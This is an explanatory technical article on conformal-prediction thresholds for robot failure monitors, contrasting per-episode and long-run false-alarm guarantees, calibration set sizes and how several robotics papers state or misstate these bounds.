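# False-alarm guarantees for robot failure monitors: per episode or averaged over the long run

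## What is a robot failure monitor, and when is its alarm false?

A robot failure monitor is a program that runs while a robot attempts a task and raises an alarm when the attempt looks likely to fail. Many robots now choose their actions using a learned program called a policy. The most general policies, vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions directly. They can attempt many tasks but often fail, which is why monitors are needed. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, put its completion rate for household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes at 56% in September 2026, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

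A monitor can also be wrong, for instance by stopping a robot that was doing fine. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, sets the alarm threshold from past data and has a proven limit on errors. Roboticists use two such limits, and either may be labeled "5%". One bounds the chance of any false alarm in a single attempt, and the other bounds how far the share of errors over a long run can stray from a target.

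In the real-robot experiments of *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure monitors for vision-language-action models (VLAs), a VLA controlled a robot arm given instructions such as "close the door". The time limit was 300 steps for this task and between 200 and 500 for the other twelve. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first step until success, failure or the time limit. At each step, the monitor computes a failure score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. If the score rises above a threshold, the alarm goes off and the arm stops.

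The score can be computed in almost any way. The monitor in *SAFE* feeds the VLA's internal activations to a small neural network trained on successful and failed episodes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images are with a measure of how widely the policy's possible next actions scatter. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations to estimate how far the task has progressed, and scores the lag behind a typical successful run. The conformal argument holds for all of these scores, and would hold even for a score that predicted failure poorly.

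### Success, failure and the two errors

Bhardwaj and colleagues count an episode as a success if the robot reaches the goal within a time limit of H steps, here 300, and as a failure otherwise. Their detection time is the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. The false-positive rate is P(detection time ≤ H | success), the probability that a successful episode contains an alarm. A successful episode with a single spike at step 299 therefore counts as a false alarm, just as one with fifty spikes does.

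This definition suits a test in which the monitor only records its alarms and the robot carries on. In service, the alarm stops the arm, so nobody finds out whether the door would have closed. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes the same loss of information in training, where a mistaken intervention ends the episode and hides every later state from the policy. So a false alarm has to mean an alarm in an episode that succeeds or, counterfactually, would have succeeded if the robot had been left alone.

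In simulation, one can test whether an episode would have succeeded, because the simulator's state can be saved and restored, unlike a real kitchen's. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restored the saved states and continued the episodes from there, 128,340 times in all. Small random disturbances to the arm's actions meant that runs from the same state could end differently. "Would have succeeded" is therefore a probability rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose a cut-off. *RESCUE* mainly uses one half.

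People can disagree about whether an episode succeeded even after it ends. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that when real robots started from unfamiliar conditions, successful episodes were often slow or jittery and had higher failure scores. They suggest that such episodes should perhaps count as failures. Counting them that way would make alarms in those episodes correct instead of false, without any change to the monitor.

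A missed failure is an episode that fails with no alarm, or with one too late to act on. Whether an alarm is too late depends on the response it triggers. Among 66 failures of one VLA, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found 14 with at least one saved state from which the policy, by their cautious estimate, still had at least an even chance of succeeding if it just continued. The count rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery move (freeze, retract, then resume the task). In the other 32, neither response offered an even chance at any state they tested, so an alarm could at best have saved time.

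Late alarms can also make a monitor look better than it is. All the failures in that data ran to the simulator's limit of 220 steps, so an alarm at step 215 would count as a detection but save only five steps. *SAFE* notes that if a simulator ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds and lets failed episodes run to the limit, a monitor that only counts steps would separate the two perfectly. The paper therefore compares scores at the same step for every episode of a task.

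### Who pays for each error

The two errors tend to affect different people. A false alarm burdens whoever runs the robot, because the arm stops and someone has to reset the scene and restart the attempt. Nomagic, a maker of warehouse robots, advertises its VLA as reducing this kind of work. The company says the VLA halved the human interventions that its robots cause, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*. A missed failure harms the owner of whatever the arm drops or, worse, a person standing near the arm, who may have had no say in setting the threshold.

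Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put a price on needless stops. In their model a reset costs one unit, each step costs a small amount, and an attempt that fails or stops begins again from the start. Stopping a failing episode early saves its remaining steps, while stopping a good one wastes a reset and a fresh attempt. Setting the savings equal to the waste gives a break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × (average cost saved per failure) / (extra cost per false alarm),

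where p is the share of episodes that fail. For an ideal detector that flags every failure at the first step, f* came to between 2.0% and 3.3%. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would then cost more than no monitor at all. One of the real monitors they tested, with a threshold aimed at 5%, did cost more: about 0.08 of a reset extra per completed task.

That result depends on the penalties in the model, which include none for a broken plate or an injured hand. The main policies were also strong, with 66 failures in 481 episodes. More false alarms are acceptable for a robot that fails in 44% of its trials, because more of its stops fall on episodes that would have failed anyway.

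Where a failure can hurt someone, catching more failures may justify more false alarms. The monitor of Römer and colleagues raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds. With constant thresholds, this rule caught 59% of failures and raised no alarm in 87% of successful episodes. A variant that needs only one of the two scores caught 93% of failures but raised no alarm in just 43% of successful episodes. Römer and colleagues suggest the variant for settings where failures could endanger people or damage expensive items. Halting in more than half of successful episodes may be acceptable for an arm working beside a patient, but it would be hard to justify in a warehouse.

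### A threshold from past episodes

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past cases, without a model of the robot or of how it fails. It reduces each of n past cases to one number, giving V₁ to Vₙ. For the arm, these cases, called the calibration set, are past successful episodes in which the monitor recorded its scores without stopping the arm. The number can be the highest failure score in the episode. A new successful episode has its own number, Vₙ₊₁.

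The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as "equally likely to appear in any order". Formally, every reordering of V₁, …, Vₙ₊₁ has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, although they are not independent. For the arm, the assumption fails if something relevant changed between calibration and the new episode, such as a heavier door, a shifted camera or a retrained policy.

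Now sort all n + 1 numbers from smallest to largest, and suppose that no two are equal. If every order is equally likely, the new number is as likely to land in one place as in any other, so its rank is uniform over 1, …, n + 1. This is the crucial step, as Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, also remark. It follows that the new number exceeds the k-th smallest calibration number with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). To keep that probability at or below a chosen level α, take

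k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number,

and make the k-th smallest calibration number the threshold. Ties can only make an excess rarer.

With 19 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 episodes' highest scores. If those scores range from 0.21 to 0.64, the threshold is 0.64. A new successful episode exceeds it only if its highest score is the largest of all twenty, which has a chance of exactly 1/20, or 5%.

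A finite threshold can guarantee the 5% bound only if the calibration set has at least 19 episodes. With 18, the formula gives k = 19, but there are only 18 numbers, so the threshold must be infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. With ten successful episodes, as Römer and colleagues had for each of their two real-robot tasks, the lowest bound a finite threshold can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. With 99 episodes, k is 95 and the bound is again 5%, but the threshold no longer depends on the single most extreme episode.

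The argument has two limits. First, the probability is marginal, meaning that it averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new case, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses. It is therefore not the false-alarm rate of the particular threshold 0.64. Second, the derivation does not involve failed episodes, and Römer and colleagues state that their bound concerns the recognition of successes, not failures. A monitor that gave each episode a single random number as its score would satisfy the 5% bound but catch only about 5% of failures.

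### Two guarantees

For the arm, the rank argument yields an episode-level guarantee:

P(any alarm in a new successful episode) ≤ α.

If the new successful episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, the probability that its score crosses the threshold at any step is at most α. *SAFE*, Römer and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all state this kind of guarantee, with thresholds that may vary during the episode. Later papers repeat the guarantee and describe its limits. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) restricts it to successful episodes under the calibration conditions, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot receives a task that is not in the calibration set.

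Gibbs and Candès set out to do without exchangeability. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), works in rounds. In each round it predicts a set of values, the true value then comes in, and the round counts as an error, a miscoverage, if that value lies outside the set. After an error the method makes its next set more generous, and after a correct round slightly less so. Its guarantee is a long-run average:

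|fraction of errors over T rounds − α| ≤ c/T,

where c is a constant that depends only on the method's starting level and its step size, which is how far it moves its level after one round. Whatever the data, the share of errors after T rounds lies within c/T of the target α, and that margin shrinks as T grows.

The second promise is about a long-run average because it allows the data to be anything at all, including a fixed sequence with no randomness. There may then be no probability to bound, so one can only count false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore call long-run coverage "the best one can generally hope for" in that setting.

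Both formulas use α, but they differ in what is counted, what is guaranteed and what must be assumed. The episode-level guarantee is for whole episodes, whereas ACI's is for rounds. On a robot, a round may be a single step, and the door-closing arm takes 300 steps per attempt. The episode-level guarantee concerns the probability of an error in an episode that has not yet happened, while ACI's concerns how often errors actually occurred in a record of T rounds. The long-run average requires no assumption about the data, but the episode-level guarantee requires exchangeability.

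## How can one bound the chance of any alarm in a successful episode?

The door-closing arm compares its failure score with the threshold up to 300 times per attempt and stops if the score exceeds it even once. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% at each comparison would therefore do little to limit the chance over the whole attempt. The rank argument also cannot be applied to the steps of a single episode, because they are not exchangeable. The score at step 200 depends on the score at step 199, and scores tend to change as the task progresses. Römer and colleagues, for instance, found that their scores were often lowest at the start. Whole episodes, however, can be exchangeable no matter how their steps depend on one another. The methods with a proven limit treat each episode as one data point and reduce it to one number before ranking.

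### A constant threshold from the highest score

Let s_t be the failure score at step t and c a constant threshold. Then

s_t > c at some step t, if and only if max_t s_t > c.

An episode contains an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. This single comparison replaces the 300 comparisons, so there is no need to model how they depend on each other.

The rank argument then bounds the chance of any alarm in a successful episode, as it did for the 19 door-closing episodes, whose highest scores gave a threshold of 0.64. Römer and colleagues prove the episode-level bound for their constant threshold in the same way. The episodes can differ in length, because each has a highest score whether it takes 120 steps or 300.

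A constant threshold can miss abnormal scores because it has to be above the peaks of most successful episodes. For example, if the score normally jumps when the gripper meets the door handle, the threshold must be higher than most of those jumps. The monitor then misses a smaller but abnormal rise during a part of the task when the score is usually low.

Scores that accumulate over time make this worse. One version of the monitor in *SAFE* adds up its neural network's outputs, each between 0 and 1, so its score never falls and the highest score of a successful episode is its final total. A constant threshold catches a failing episode only after its score exceeds nearly all of those totals, and by then a successful attempt would often be over.

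Xu and colleagues saw such delays with STAC, an earlier monitor that accumulates the disagreement between successive action predictions. On a simulated task in which a robot puts a square nut on a peg, STAC with its original constant threshold took 352 steps on average to detect a failure, while successful episodes took 151. A threshold that varied over time reduced the average detection time to 119 steps. Detection became faster in all eight settings they tried. Weighted accuracy, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of successes that raised no alarm, rose in five settings and fell in three.

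### A threshold that follows the course of the task

The time-varying threshold in these papers comes from statistics. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, wanted to predict whole curves, such as a child's growth rate from age 4 to 18. They construct a band that contains an entire new curve with a chosen probability. The failure scores of an episode also form a curve, and the top edge of the band can serve as the alarm threshold. The construction has four steps:

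1. Split the successful calibration episodes at random into two parts. Let l be the number of episodes in the second part.
2. From the first part, compute the mean score μ(t) at each step and a positive width function w(t), usually larger where successful scores vary more.
3. For each episode in the second part, compute its largest scaled deviation, R = max_t |s_t − μ(t)| / w(t).
4. Sort these l numbers and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = (1 − α)(l + 1), rounded up. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + q·w(t).

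A new episode leaves the band at some step if and only if its R exceeds q. The rank argument therefore applies to R just as it did to the highest score. If no two values of R are equal, the probability that a new successful episode leaves the band is exactly ⌊(l + 1)α⌋ / (l + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. This probability is never more than α.

An episode that leaves the band through the bottom raises no alarm, so Römer and colleagues discard the lower edge and note that the bound still holds. One could also drop the absolute value in step 3 and rank only upward deviations. The same argument would apply, and the threshold could not get higher.

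The split leaves less data for each part, but the proof needs it. Diquigiovanni and colleagues point out that if the second part also determined w(t), its values of R would no longer be exchangeable with that of the new episode, because the calibration episodes would have influenced the w(t) used to compute R and the new episode would not.

If the width function is computed from the first part alone, it affects only the size of the band. Doubling w(t) halves q and leaves the band unchanged, so only the function's shape matters. Diquigiovanni and colleagues propose setting aside the most extreme curves in the first part, then taking the largest distance from the mean among the remaining curves at each point. On growth data for 39 boys, bands meant to contain half of all new curves had an average width of 3.33 cm per year with a constant width function, 3.11 with the standard deviation and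 2.69 with the proposed rule. For 54 girls, the corresponding widths were 2.90, 3.24 and 2.81.

### An example with seven episodes

Suppose the arm has closed the door successfully seven times, and the monitor scored each attempt at four moments. The scores below are invented. Episodes 1 to 3 are the first part of the split, and episodes 4 to 7 are the second. With four episodes in the second part, the lowest bound on the chance of a false alarm that a finite threshold can guarantee is 1/5, so α is 20%.

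| | Start | Approach | Grip | Close | Largest scaled deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Episode 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Episode 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Width | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Episode 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Episode 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Episode 6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
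| Episode 7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Threshold | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | |

The width is the largest distance from the mean among the first three episodes. Episode 7 deviates most while the robot is closing the door, when its score of 0.50 is two widths (0.20) above the mean. Since k is 0.8 × 5 = 4, q is the largest of the four deviations, 2.0, and the threshold is the mean plus two widths.

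A constant threshold doesn't require splitting the episodes, so it can use all seven. For α = 20%, the threshold is the largest of the seven episodes' highest scores, 0.72. Suppose the gripper slips off the handle during closing and the scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, and 0.65. The last score exceeds the band's threshold of 0.50, so the band catches the failure, but the constant threshold misses it.

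The band can also do worse than the constant threshold. Suppose the arm misses the handle, grips it on a second try and closes the door a little late, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.62. The band raises a false alarm because the usual peak comes at an unusual time, but the constant threshold does not. Römer and colleagues describe this problem and suggest that a constant threshold may suit tasks that a robot can complete at different speeds. They also note that a time-varying threshold needs enough calibration scores at every step, so one may have to pad the shorter episodes.

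### Why a separate quantile at each step does not bound the episode

One shortcut is to set each step's threshold to a quantile of the calibration scores at that step. With episodes 4 to 7 and α = 20%, the thresholds are the highest of the four scores at each step: 0.15, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.50. Each is at or below the band's threshold for that step, so the monitor becomes more sensitive. At any single step, a new successful episode exceeds the threshold with probability 1/5, as intended.

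The trouble is that the episode gets four chances. Among the calibration episodes, episode 5 has the highest score at the start, episode 6 during approach and grip, and episode 7 while closing. A new episode triggers an alarm if it has the highest of the five scores at any moment. Since the five episodes are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be one of those that lead somewhere. Therefore

P(any alarm) = (expected number of episodes that lead at some moment) / 5.

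If one episode led throughout, the chance of a false alarm would be 1/5. If three different episodes led, as among the calibration episodes here, it would be 3/5, and if a different one led at each moment, it would be 4/5. The same reasoning applies to 19 calibration episodes and a 5% quantile at each step. If an average of six of the twenty episodes led at some point in the 300 steps, the chance would be 6/20, or 30%.

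The number of episodes that have the highest score at some step depends on how scores move together over time, which the separate quantiles don't capture. The fraction of successful episodes with any alarm can therefore be anywhere from the rate for one step to that rate times the number of steps, up to 100%. The band avoids this problem because each episode has only one R, so only one episode can have the largest.

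Diquigiovanni and colleagues warn that joining separate intervals can give coverage of the whole curve "dramatically lower than the desired one". In a simulation, they built a band from 198 random wavy curves, with the standard deviation as its width function, to contain 90% of new curves in full. When they checked it against 200,000 new curves, it contained about 98% of them at any single point. Limiting the chance that a curve left the band anywhere to 10% therefore meant limiting the chance at each point to about 2%.

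### The band in robot monitors

Xu and colleagues applied the band to robot policies with a method called FAIL-Detect. It learns only from successful demonstrations to compute a failure score from the policy's inputs or outputs. It then calibrates a band on successful episodes. Their most consistent score comes from a generative model that turns familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution. An observation that the model maps far from the center of that distribution gets a high score.

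Xu and colleagues state the episode-level guarantee for this threshold, but the procedure they describe differs from the proof in two ways. First, it defines the deviation as the mean minus the score, which measures how far an episode falls below the mean. An upper threshold needs the opposite sign, so this is presumably a misprint. Second, it takes the plain (1 − α)-quantile of the deviations, without the 1 added to l in (1 − α)(l + 1).

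The second detail matters when data are scarce. For one policy on the nut-and-peg task, Xu and colleagues used 269 successes to compute the mean and 629 to set the band's width. With 629 episodes and α = 5%, the plain quantile, with its rank rounded up, allows false alarms in 5.1% of successes. For folding a towel with two real robot arms, they had only 7 successes for the mean and 23 for the width. With 23, the plain quantile is the 22nd smallest deviation, and a new success has a 2/24, or 8.3%, chance of exceeding it. The correct rank is the 23rd, which lowers that chance to 1/24, or 4.2%.

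The user must also choose α, because the theory does not set it. When Xu and colleagues tested ten values from 1% to 20% with one of their scores, weighted accuracy on the nut task rose from 0.62 at 1% to 0.76 at 20%. On a task in which two simulated arms pass a hammer between them, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. They advise choosing a small α where false alarms are especially harmful.

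*SAFE* uses the same band for VLAs, with the width rule that ignores extreme curves. The calibration episodes are successes held out of training, on tasks that the monitor's neural network trained on. The paper states the episode-level guarantee, but the calibration episodes belong to a set also used to choose the network's settings. Because the score was selected partly for working well on that set, a new episode is not strictly exchangeable with the calibration episodes. On tasks left out of both training and calibration, the share of successes without an alarm fell below 1 − α on three of five benchmarks.

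The paper also claims that when the score leaves the band, one can declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α". This does not follow from the bound, which only limits how often successful episodes trigger alarms. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails and how many of its failures the monitor catches.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) trains a different score for VLAs but still sets its threshold with the same one-sided band. It reports results averaged over α = 15%, 20% and 25%. Even if the guarantee holds, the highest of these settings allows alarms in up to a quarter of successful episodes.

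### Two scores, and what the guarantee costs

Proposition 1 of Römer and colleagues shows that the two scores in their monitor, FIPER, have at most probability α of exceeding their thresholds together at any step of a new successful episode. Both scores can exceed their thresholds together only if the first score exceeds its own at some step, and calibration already limits the probability of that to α. The argument holds however strongly the two scores depend on each other. It does not apply to a monitor that needs only one score to exceed its threshold, because the two error probabilities can then add up to 2α.

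The proposition covers the functional band and the constant threshold. Römer and colleagues also tested a threshold that treats each step separately. The main text defines it as the quantile of the calibration scores at that step, and the appendix as their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, with the multiple taken from the normal distribution. Neither version controls the whole episode, and they state that the proposition does not apply to it. With both scores required, the three thresholds performed as follows, on average over five tasks and ten levels of α from 1% to 10%:

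| Threshold | Covered by Proposition 1 | Successes left unflagged | Failures detected | Detection time (share of maximum episode length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional band | Yes | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Constant | Yes | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Separate for each step | No | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

The main results use the threshold in the last row. Römer and colleagues tuned the type of threshold, choosing the one that scored best on a measure that rewards early detection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct classification for successes and failures, is 0.78. The band also reaches 0.78, but with fewer false alarms, more missed failures and later detection. The monitor with the chosen threshold detects about nine failures in ten at 30% of the maximum episode length, but it has no episode-level guarantee and raises false alarms in 35% of successes. On a task of pushing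 a T-shaped block, it raised false alarms in 56% of successes.

Even the thresholds covered by the proposition exceeded their nominal false-alarm rates. Averaged over the ten levels, the false-alarm rate was 16% for the band and 13% for the constant threshold, but would have been at most 5.5% if the bound had applied. This does not refute the proposition, because the tests did not meet its conditions. Of the 1,540 test episodes, 1,090 had a shifted setup, such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a new position. These episodes produced about 171 of the 260 successes in a block-sorting task. On the two real-robot tasks, every test episode was shifted.

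Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to these shifts, but they mention another possible cause. They trained the novelty detector behind one of the two scores on the same episodes that they used for calibration, although the proof requires separate sets. A detector usually gives lower scores to its training episodes than to new ones, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low.

The third problem is the small number of calibration episodes. Each real-robot task has ten, which is too few for a finite constant threshold when α is below 1/11, and nine of the ten levels in the average are below that. The band splits these episodes into two parts, leaving at most nine for the second, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm chance below 10%. The published averages do not show how much each of the three problems contributed.

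Römer and colleagues conclude that the covered thresholds are better suited to detecting failures already under way than to predicting them early. The choice of α may partly explain why they seem less sensitive than separate quantiles at each step. Per-step quantiles set at "5%" trigger alarms in far more than 5% of successful episodes, so they are bound to look more sensitive than a band set at the same level. It would be fairer to increase the band's α until both methods triggered alarms in equally many successful episodes. The band might then detect failures as early, with a guarantee that matched its actual false-alarm rate, but Römer and colleagues report results only for α up to 10%.

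## What is the 5% in an episode-level guarantee a percentage of?

The 5% is a percentage of imagined repetitions of the whole procedure: record 19 successful episodes, set the threshold at their highest score, then run one more successful episode. The last episode contains an alarm in at most 5% of these repetitions. A deployed robot does the first two steps only once. Its threshold then stays at, say, 0.64, and the monitor compares every later episode with that number.

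This threshold's false-alarm rate is the share of all successful episodes under the same conditions whose highest score is above 0.64. The rate might be 12% if the 19 calibration episodes went unusually smoothly, or 1% if one of them was unusually rough. The 5% guarantee is marginal, so it limits only the average of these rates over all the calibration sets that could have been recorded.

Robot papers do not always make this clear. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, call their bound marginal. But Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the bound for STAC as limiting "the false positive rate", and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives a "guaranteed false alarm rate of at most" α. A reader could easily take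 either phrase to describe one particular monitor on one robot.

### The false-alarm rate of one threshold

If the episodes are independent and their scores continuous, the rate of a single threshold follows a known distribution, whatever the robot or the score. Give each calibration episode a number U, the share of all successful episodes that have a higher peak score. U is near 0 for the roughest episodes and near 1 for the smoothest, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The threshold is the k-th lowest of the n peaks, so its false-alarm rate is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity has a Beta distribution:

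false-alarm rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k), with k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The mean of this distribution is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, point out that a practitioner gets one draw from the distribution, while the guarantee constrains only its mean.

Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful episodes for each of their simulated tasks. For a constant threshold with α = 10%, k is 0.9 × 51 = 45.9, rounded up to 46, so the threshold is the fifth-highest of the 50 peak scores. Its false-alarm rate follows Beta(5, 46), with a mean of 5/51, or about 9.8%. The rate is above 10% if the threshold is below the score that exactly 10% of successful episodes exceed, which happens when at most four of the 50 calibration episodes exceed that score. By the binomial distribution, someone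 who follows the procedure correctly therefore has a 43% chance of deploying a monitor whose true rate is above the stated 10%, and an 11% chance of deploying one whose rate is above 15%.

Collecting more episodes does not make this less likely, but it does make the excess smaller. With α = 5%, the chance that the rate exceeds 5% is 38% for 19 episodes, 44% for 99 and 48% for 999. In nine calibration sets out of ten, the rate is below 11.4% with 19 episodes, 7.9% with 99 and 5.9% with 999.

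Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show the spread in a simulation. They built a warning rule 1,000 times, each time from 30 fresh examples and with a target error rate of 10%. The average error rate stayed within the limits their theory predicts, but the rates of individual rules varied around it. With 60 or 120 examples, the rates moved closer to the target. Their rule limits missed failures instead of false alarms, but chance variation in the calibration data affects it in much the same way.

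To reduce this luck, the monitor in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* splits the held-out successes in half at random 32 times, computes a threshold from each split and uses the average. Averaging reduces the effect of any one split, but it cannot remove the luck of the held-out set itself, because all 32 splits come from it. The average is also not the k-th smallest of any set of scores, so the rank argument no longer proves the stated bound.

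### How many successes a threshold needs

A finite threshold exists only if k is at most n. This means (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 10% bound needs at least 9 episodes, a 5% bound needs 19 and a 1% bound needs 99. A time-varying band needs that many in the second part of its split, plus the episodes used to set its mean and width. With an even split, the totals are 38 for 5% and 198 for 1%.

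Huang and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 19 successes per task, the minimum. The monitor watches a surgical research robot perform four tasks, two in simulation and two on real hardware. They also tried a band and took its shape from expert demonstrations, which left all 19 successes for the ranking.

The appendix to Römer and colleagues' paper defines the constant threshold with the correct rank. With their ten successes per real-robot task, a monitor that followed this formula would never raise an alarm at nine of their ten levels of α, so its average detection rate could not exceed 10%. Yet they report that three comparison monitors with constant thresholds had an average detection rate of 100% over the same ten levels in a real-robot chair-pushing task. The experiments must have used finite thresholds where the formula gives none. If these were the highest of the ten peaks, the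 bound they could claim was 9.1% at every level, including the one labeled 1%.

For the band, the same appendix uses the plain quantile, without the correction for small samples. If the ten episodes were split evenly and the rank rounded up, this quantile would be the largest of five deviations at every level from 1% to 10%. A new successful episode exceeds the largest of five with probability 1/6, or 17%. Römer and colleagues suggest that a larger calibration set might bring false-alarm rates closer to the target. It would help with the plain quantile, whose error shrinks as the set grows. With the corrected rank, a small set makes the false-alarm rate less predictable but does not raise its average above α.

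*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) also uses the plain quantile for a band, but it states this and calls the resulting level approximate. It reports false alarms as a share of steps, although the band's level applies to whole episodes, so the percentages are easy to misread. Its monitors flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps at α = 5%, and between 10% and 15% at α = 99%. At α = 99%, the band is so narrow that almost every successful episode leaves it at some point, yet the share of flagged steps looks moderate.

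### An average over tasks

The guarantee also averages over everything that varies between episodes, including the task. Suppose a VLA performs ten tasks that are equally common among its successes, and the calibration set is a random sample of the same mixture. The episodes are then exchangeable, so the 5% bound holds, but the false-alarm rate could still be 0% on nine tasks and 50% on the tenth. This can happen when one task normally produces higher scores than the others. Anyone who used the robot mainly for that task would see it stop in about half of the attempts that would have succeeded.

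Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each category of episodes separately, which gives each task its own bound but multiplies the data requirement. For the 13 real-robot tasks in *SAFE*, a 5% bound on each would take at least 13 × 19 = 247 successes, and it would not cover an instruction that nobody had tried. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes monitors with a separate constant threshold for each task, set at the plain 90% quantile of the peaks. With 20 calibration episodes, that threshold would be the 18th-lowest peak, which a new success exceeds with probability 3/21, or 14%.

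Even when each task is calibrated separately, its measured false-alarm rate can exceed 5% by chance. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the monitor using the wrist camera raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful episodes, or 2.5%. Both came from the task of placing a ring over a post, where the rate was 2 in 20, or 10%. That 10% is compatible with the 5% bound. At least two of the 20 test episodes exceed the threshold whenever the two highest of the 39 calibration and test peaks both belong to test episodes, which has a probability of 20/39 × 19/38, or 26%.

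The low pooled figure is not strong evidence that every task has a low rate, either. With 19 calibration episodes, a task has about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of a true false-alarm rate above 10%. With four tasks and independent calibration sets, the chance that at least one exceeds 10% is 44%. When Huang and colleagues trained their model four times with different random seeds, the pooled false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, close to the nominal 5%.

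### One user or a whole fleet

Whether a marginal guarantee is enough may depend on who relies on it. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) discusses this for a system that warns drivers of danger, whose method bounds the share of dangerous situations that get no warning. Most drivers will not experience more than one collision, so they have little reason to care whether the system's errors cluster. A company with a large fleet does have reason to care, because the guarantee allows many warnings to fail together. Luo and colleagues found no high correlation between such failures in two real driving datasets, but their theorem does not rule it out.

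Sharing a threshold is enough to make robot monitors' errors correlated, even if the episodes themselves are independent. Suppose a company calibrates on 19 episodes and copies the threshold to every door-closing arm it sells. If those episodes happen to produce a low threshold, every arm will be more prone to false alarms. The first false alarm is therefore evidence that the threshold is low. If the first successful episode after calibration contains an alarm, the chance of one in the next successful episode rises from 1/20 (5%) to 2/21 (9.5%).

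If 1,000 arms each complete 100 successful episodes a day, a 5% rate means 5,000 false alarms a day. But there is a 14% chance that the shared threshold gives a rate above 10%, and the company should then expect more than 10,000 a day until it recalibrates. If each arm instead had its own threshold, set from its own 19 calibration episodes, the daily total would probably stay near 5,000, although about 14% of the arms would have rates above 10%.

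The owner of a single arm is in some ways more like the company than the driver. Collisions are rare, but an arm may close doors all day with the same threshold. Its owner sees the false-alarm rate of that threshold, not the average over thresholds that other calibration sets would have produced.

### A guarantee for the threshold in use

Such an owner would want a stronger statement: "with 90% confidence, this threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%". The 90% means that the procedure produces a threshold that meets the 5% limit for at least 90% of the calibration sets that could be drawn. The calculation below assumes that the episodes are independent, whereas the marginal guarantee only requires them to be exchangeable.

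The cheapest way to obtain the statement is to set the threshold at the highest of the n calibration peaks. Its rate exceeds α only if all n episodes stayed below the score that a share α of successes exceed. This has probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to bring that down to 10%:

n ≥ log(0.1) / log(1 − α).

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Episodes for the marginal guarantee | Episodes for 90% confidence | The same, by Hoeffding's inequality |
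|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 116 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 461 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 11,513 |

The last column follows the reasoning of Luo and colleagues, who say that high confidence requires on the order of 1/α² episodes, compared with 1/α for the marginal guarantee. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed fraction can stray from the true probability. It overestimates the number of episodes needed when the observed fraction is close to zero. The exact calculation gives about 2.3/α episodes, a little over twice the marginal minimum.

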